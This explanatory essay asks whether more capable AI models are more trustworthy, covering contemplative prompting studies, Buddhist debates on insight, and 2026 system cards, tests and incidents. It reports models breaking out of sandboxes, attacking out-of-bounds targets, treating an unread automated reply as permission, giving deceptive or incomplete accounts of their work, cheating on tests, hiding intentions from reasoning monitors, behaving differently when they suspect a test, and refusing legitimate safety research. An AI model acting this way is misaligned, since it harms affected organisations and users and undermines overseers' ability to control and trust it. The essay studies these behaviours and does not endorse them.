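An effect size of 0.96 is large. But emptiness, which is close to the traditional insight that nothing has a fixed essence, had the smallest effect, which could have been due to chance. A direct instruction to care about suffering had a larger effect.

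The scores are also hard to interpret because GPT-4o judged its own answers, and 40% of the score was for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance. Another 10% was for acknowledging uncertainty, which several of the prompts told the model to do. An average improvement of about 31 points in this half of the score alone would account for the entire 15-point gain, even if the answers were no less harmful. In one example, a man asked for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend leaving him. Even without added instructions, the model refused and suggested an honest conversation. With the contemplative prompt, it gave similar advice but added that relationships are impermanent and separate selves are an illusion.

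Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original proposal, have since run a better test. They gave models a 171-word contemplative prompt, followed by 300 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). In models with room to improve, the prompt sharply increased the share of safe answers to the harmful requests and barely increased refusals of the harmless ones, which suggests a practical benefit.

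It isn't good evidence of insight, though. Telling models "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" also sharply increased safe answers, though the models refused many more harmless requests too. In another test, the models answered more safely after long conversations with copies of themselves, particularly if those conversations had ended in spiritual bliss. However, the conversations that ended in bliss mostly came from different models than those that didn't, and DeepSeek V4 Flash also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic. Lopez-Sola and colleagues accept that the spiritual content may have mattered less than the long, stable conversation.

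A prompt also affects only the conversation it is part of. If a short prompt can make a model speak like a sage, another can probably make it stop. Insight, as defined here, changes how someone lives, so we wouldn't say a man had gained it if he were compassionate only while holding a card that told him to be.

### Does care drive intelligence?

Some Buddhist thinkers believe that care leads to intelligence, the reverse of the usual hope. Buddhistdoor Global's *Building Bodhisattvas* describes the theory behind Doctor and colleagues' work as a loop. A system perceives "stress", a mismatch between how things are and how they should be. Care is its concern to reduce stress, and intelligence is its ability to find and deal with it. A system that looks for more kinds of stress to relieve has to become more intelligent. The ideal is the bodhisattva, who vows to help all beings and so has an unlimited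 amount to learn.

The loop may explain why an intelligent system needs to want something, but not why it would want to relieve suffering. In this theory, "care" covers any concern to close a gap between how things are and how the system thinks they should be, so a paperclip maximiser cares about the shortage of paperclips. A doctor who wants to treat everyone in a city has to learn far more than one who treats only her family, but a general who wants to conquer the city also has a lot to learn.

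Laukkonen and colleagues go further and say that, on this view, increasing intelligence and increasing compassion are the same thing. The theory doesn't support that. Even if wider compassion always made a mind more intelligent, a mind could also become intelligent in other ways, just as exercise makes people tired but so do other things. Buddhistdoor Global makes more reasonable use of the idea by presenting the bodhisattva as a model for developers to aim for.

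### Does insight require experience?

In *Reconsidering Intelligence*, Cheng (2026) argues that an AI could reproduce the words of the Buddha and still have no wisdom, because it would remain an object, without consciousness or spiritual discernment. Speakers at a 2025 London symposium on Buddhism and AI made similar objections. One said that AI lacks the "knowing and clear" mind in which human thoughts and feelings occur, according to Scammell's *Emptiness and Emerging AI*. If insight means recognizing that one's own experience of being a self is misleading, a system without any experience cannot have it.

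The speakers also acknowledged that the lack of a fixed self can't be what separates a language model from a monk, because in their own Buddhist tradition people have no fixed self either. The difference would have to be that the monk is conscious and the model isn't, which nobody can yet test.

Laukkonen and colleagues reply that an AI may not need experience to behave well. An AI that monitored its own aims and treated others' suffering as a problem to solve might, without experiencing anything, act as an enlightened person would. That could be almost as good for the people it affects. But anyone who accepts this reply has to give up the idea that machines would be good because they had understood something profound. Their good conduct would come from their design or training, and developers would have to check it like any other behaviour.

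What models say about the self tells us little about whether they have spiritual insight. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire about their worldviews, all eight endorsed the statement that the highest state of consciousness goes beyond the ego. One of them was GPT-4.1 nano, which gave safe answers to harmful requests much less often than the Claude models did. Scammell reports that the symposium discussed better tests of wisdom, since language is only a rough guide to it. One suggestion was to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see whether it gets angry. The result would be useful to know before using the model on a helpline. But a model may have no irritation to overcome, so staying calm may not show the patience it would in a person.

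## How the most capable AI systems behave in safety tests and in use

In 2026, developers released increasingly capable models, often only weeks apart. The system cards they published with these models are the most direct record of whether AI became more trustworthy as it became more capable. Many of the models can work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent may have access to the internet and private files, and many chances to take shortcuts its user wouldn't approve of.

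### Better behaved but more dangerous

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, describes the model as the best-aligned the company had trained, by nearly every measure it had. A well-aligned model behaves as its developers intend. This overlaps with trustworthiness, but a company could align a model with aims that are bad for everyone else.

In the same card, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's view that the model was unusually well behaved but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

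Both statements can be true, because risk depends on what a model is able to do as well as on what it tends to do. Let p be the share of tasks on which a model oversteps its limits, and s the chance that it succeeds in doing harm when it does. The rate of harm per task is then p × s. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversteps its limits (p) | 2% | 1% |
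| Succeeds when it oversteps (s) | 5% | 40% |
| Harm per task (p × s) | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The newer model oversteps half as often but does four times as much harm. To do no more harm than the older model, it would have to overstep on only 0.25% of tasks. People also tend to give more capable models more to do. If they gave the newer model ten times as many tasks, it would do forty times as much harm as the older one. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic noted that the model was better at working around restrictions and that people were using it more autonomously than any earlier model.

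Success rates can also rise suddenly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. Breaking in was the assigned task, so these results don't show a tendency to misbehave. But Sol couldn't have done this kind of damage even if it were inclined to. Astra could, so safety depends on its inclinations and on the safeguards around it.

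### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's system cards don't show steady improvement in alignment. Claude Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5 and had a similarly low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, but Anthropic found that some kinds had increased. Opus 4.8 was clearly better than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic found it much less likely than any earlier model to keep quiet about flawed code. The later Mythos 5 was slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal activity suggested that it recognised these as transgressions at the time, so this looks like another gap between judgement and action.

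In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. The company rated the risk as very low, though higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk one step higher, as "low".

The change in the risk rating mostly suggests that Anthropic's earlier ratings were too confident, rather than that Opus 5.5 behaved worse than Opus 5. Anthropic had already changed the rating on 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and gave greater uncertainty as the reason. It had recently disclosed how some of its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. One of them was Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, and Anthropic had rated the risk from Fable 5 as very low.

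These ratings also concern only catastrophic harm, which is much narrower than trustworthiness, so a model that regularly told customers small lies could still get the best rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its conclusion partly on how the models tend to behave, but also on their limited ability to act covertly and on safeguards.

Opus 5.5 had mixed results on more ordinary safety tests. Compared with Opus 5, it did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual safeguards, it was the most likely of the models to help with legitimate security work, but also the least likely to refuse malicious requests. Both results may come from the same tendency to help.

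### Five models on the same test

Models are easier to compare when they have all taken the same test. In November 2026, Anthropic published results for five of them on more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that is supposed to contain a model. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could complete most of the tasks only by going outside it. A trustworthy model would leave those tasks unfinished. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

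| Model | Share of tasks on which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is the best evidence in the 2026 reports that a more capable model can also behave much better. Mythos 5.2 overstepped less than a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, so it would do more harm per task only if its success rate were more than twelve times as high.

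The improvement probably came from how Anthropic trained the models rather than from greater capability. Opus 5.5 came out only three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and had similar abilities, matching or beating it on many of Anthropic's tests, but it went outside the sandbox about a sixth as often. Anthropic also had good reason to train against this behaviour after the summer's disclosures.

Part of the improvement may also come from the models recognising that they are being tested. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced doubts about whether a situation was real. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It kept its rating at "low", although Mythos 5.2's greater skill at acting covertly weakened parts of the argument for that rating. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the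 rating.

### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as its most aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

AISI tested the same two models and found the opposite. It gave them a simulated security exercise and recorded whether they attacked software that was out of bounds. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack, tampering with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks touched no real systems, and AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI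 uses to block such attacks.

OpenAI designed its test in response to an incident that July, so Astra's training may have dealt with that particular failure without making the model more cautious in general. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues for this explanation, citing simulated coding work in which the most serious kind of misbehaviour was about half as common in Astra as in Sol, while milder kinds were almost equally common. This is weaker evidence than the post suggests, because any sensible developer would work hardest on the worst behaviour. But the general worry is reasonable, and AISI says that nobody yet has a good way to find failures that earlier models haven't shown.

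AISI's percentages also count completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's tendency to overstep and its ability to succeed. If both models had tried to attack in 40% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would have been almost the same as AISI's, even though the models were equally inclined to attack. But greater skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unauthorised activities more often than Sol.

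Astra was better than the older models at asking for permission, often doing so before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside those limits. It may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated, so we can't assume it would do this at the same rate in real life.

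### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

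This is a clear counterexample to the idea that each more capable model will be more trustworthy. It's hard to say how big a counterexample it is, because OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* only that the model did worse in two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report didn't identify them, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

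The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which is stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. Persistence can cause the same problem in people, as when a plumber determined to fix a leak breaks into the flat upstairs to reach the pipe. If developers reward a model mainly for finishing tasks, they may make it more capable but less trustworthy.

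OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, according to the passages of OpenAI's system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from systems that monitor its reasoning.

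Capability rose from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, while behaviour apparently got worse in the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra and then mostly recovered in GPT-6.2. Engadget reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that OpenAI had said it would keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2, the recovery came from post-training.

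Forkast reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated. The cheating included exploiting faults in the tests to get better scores.

### Incidents outside the tests

Some of this behaviour has affected real organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

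Anthropic later studied why the models had acted this way. In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers then edited the record of the incident to make that evidence more obvious and let the model continue. It acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but attacked anyway. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given. This is good evidence that they weren't pursuing a secret plan of their own, but a system can also do harm while keeping strictly to its task, as a paperclip maximiser would.

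Other incidents were less serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Engadget reported that OpenAI found more than 50 cases of its agents posting ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing websites.

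We can't turn these cases into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Agents are also doing more work, and companies have started to look harder for misbehaviour, so reports could rise even if newer models behaved better. The incidents show that models sometimes overstep their limits outside simulations, and that a model may do so after considering that the harm could be real.

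The companies don't seem to expect capability to solve this problem by itself. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and its *Path to Astra* says it used the time partly to strengthen alignment training. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model until January 2027 to improve its security and its alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution and that no particular incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

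### How far to trust the reports

Most of these results come from companies that want to sell the models. They have published many unflattering results, which makes their reports more credible, but they also decide what to test and how to describe it. Anthropic told Congress that its July incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also reports that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

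David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, his main complaint was about the companies' culture. His complaint is a reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't show that the reports' figures are wrong.

A company can also report its results accurately but draw too strong a conclusion from them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic sometimes did this, for example by reassuring readers with a comparison that the company's other findings put in doubt. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

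The tests keep changing too. OpenAI introduced new alignment evaluations with GPT-6 Astra, and it would have to run them on its older models to show a trend. Even then, the trend wouldn't show how capability affects behaviour, because developers change their post-training with nearly every release. To measure that effect, a developer would have to give models of different capability the same post-training and the same tests.

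### Using capable models for good

Capable AI can do a lot of good without having good aims of its own, because people can direct it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, has used successive Claude models to find security flaws before attackers do. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws to find, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results. The skill that makes a model dangerous when it oversteps protects Firefox users here because of what Mozilla asked it to do.

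People could direct models to work on AI safety in the same way, by having them look for faults in other models and test fixes. Researchers would need some assurance that the models weren't secretly sabotaging the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with safety-related work. Refusals make the models less useful, but researchers can at least see them and give the job to someone else.

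A model could do excellent safety research without caring about anyone, if people could check its results. But the same abilities speed up the development of more powerful models. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's AI research and development about 1.9 times faster. Whether this makes future models safer depends partly on how much of the extra research goes into safety.
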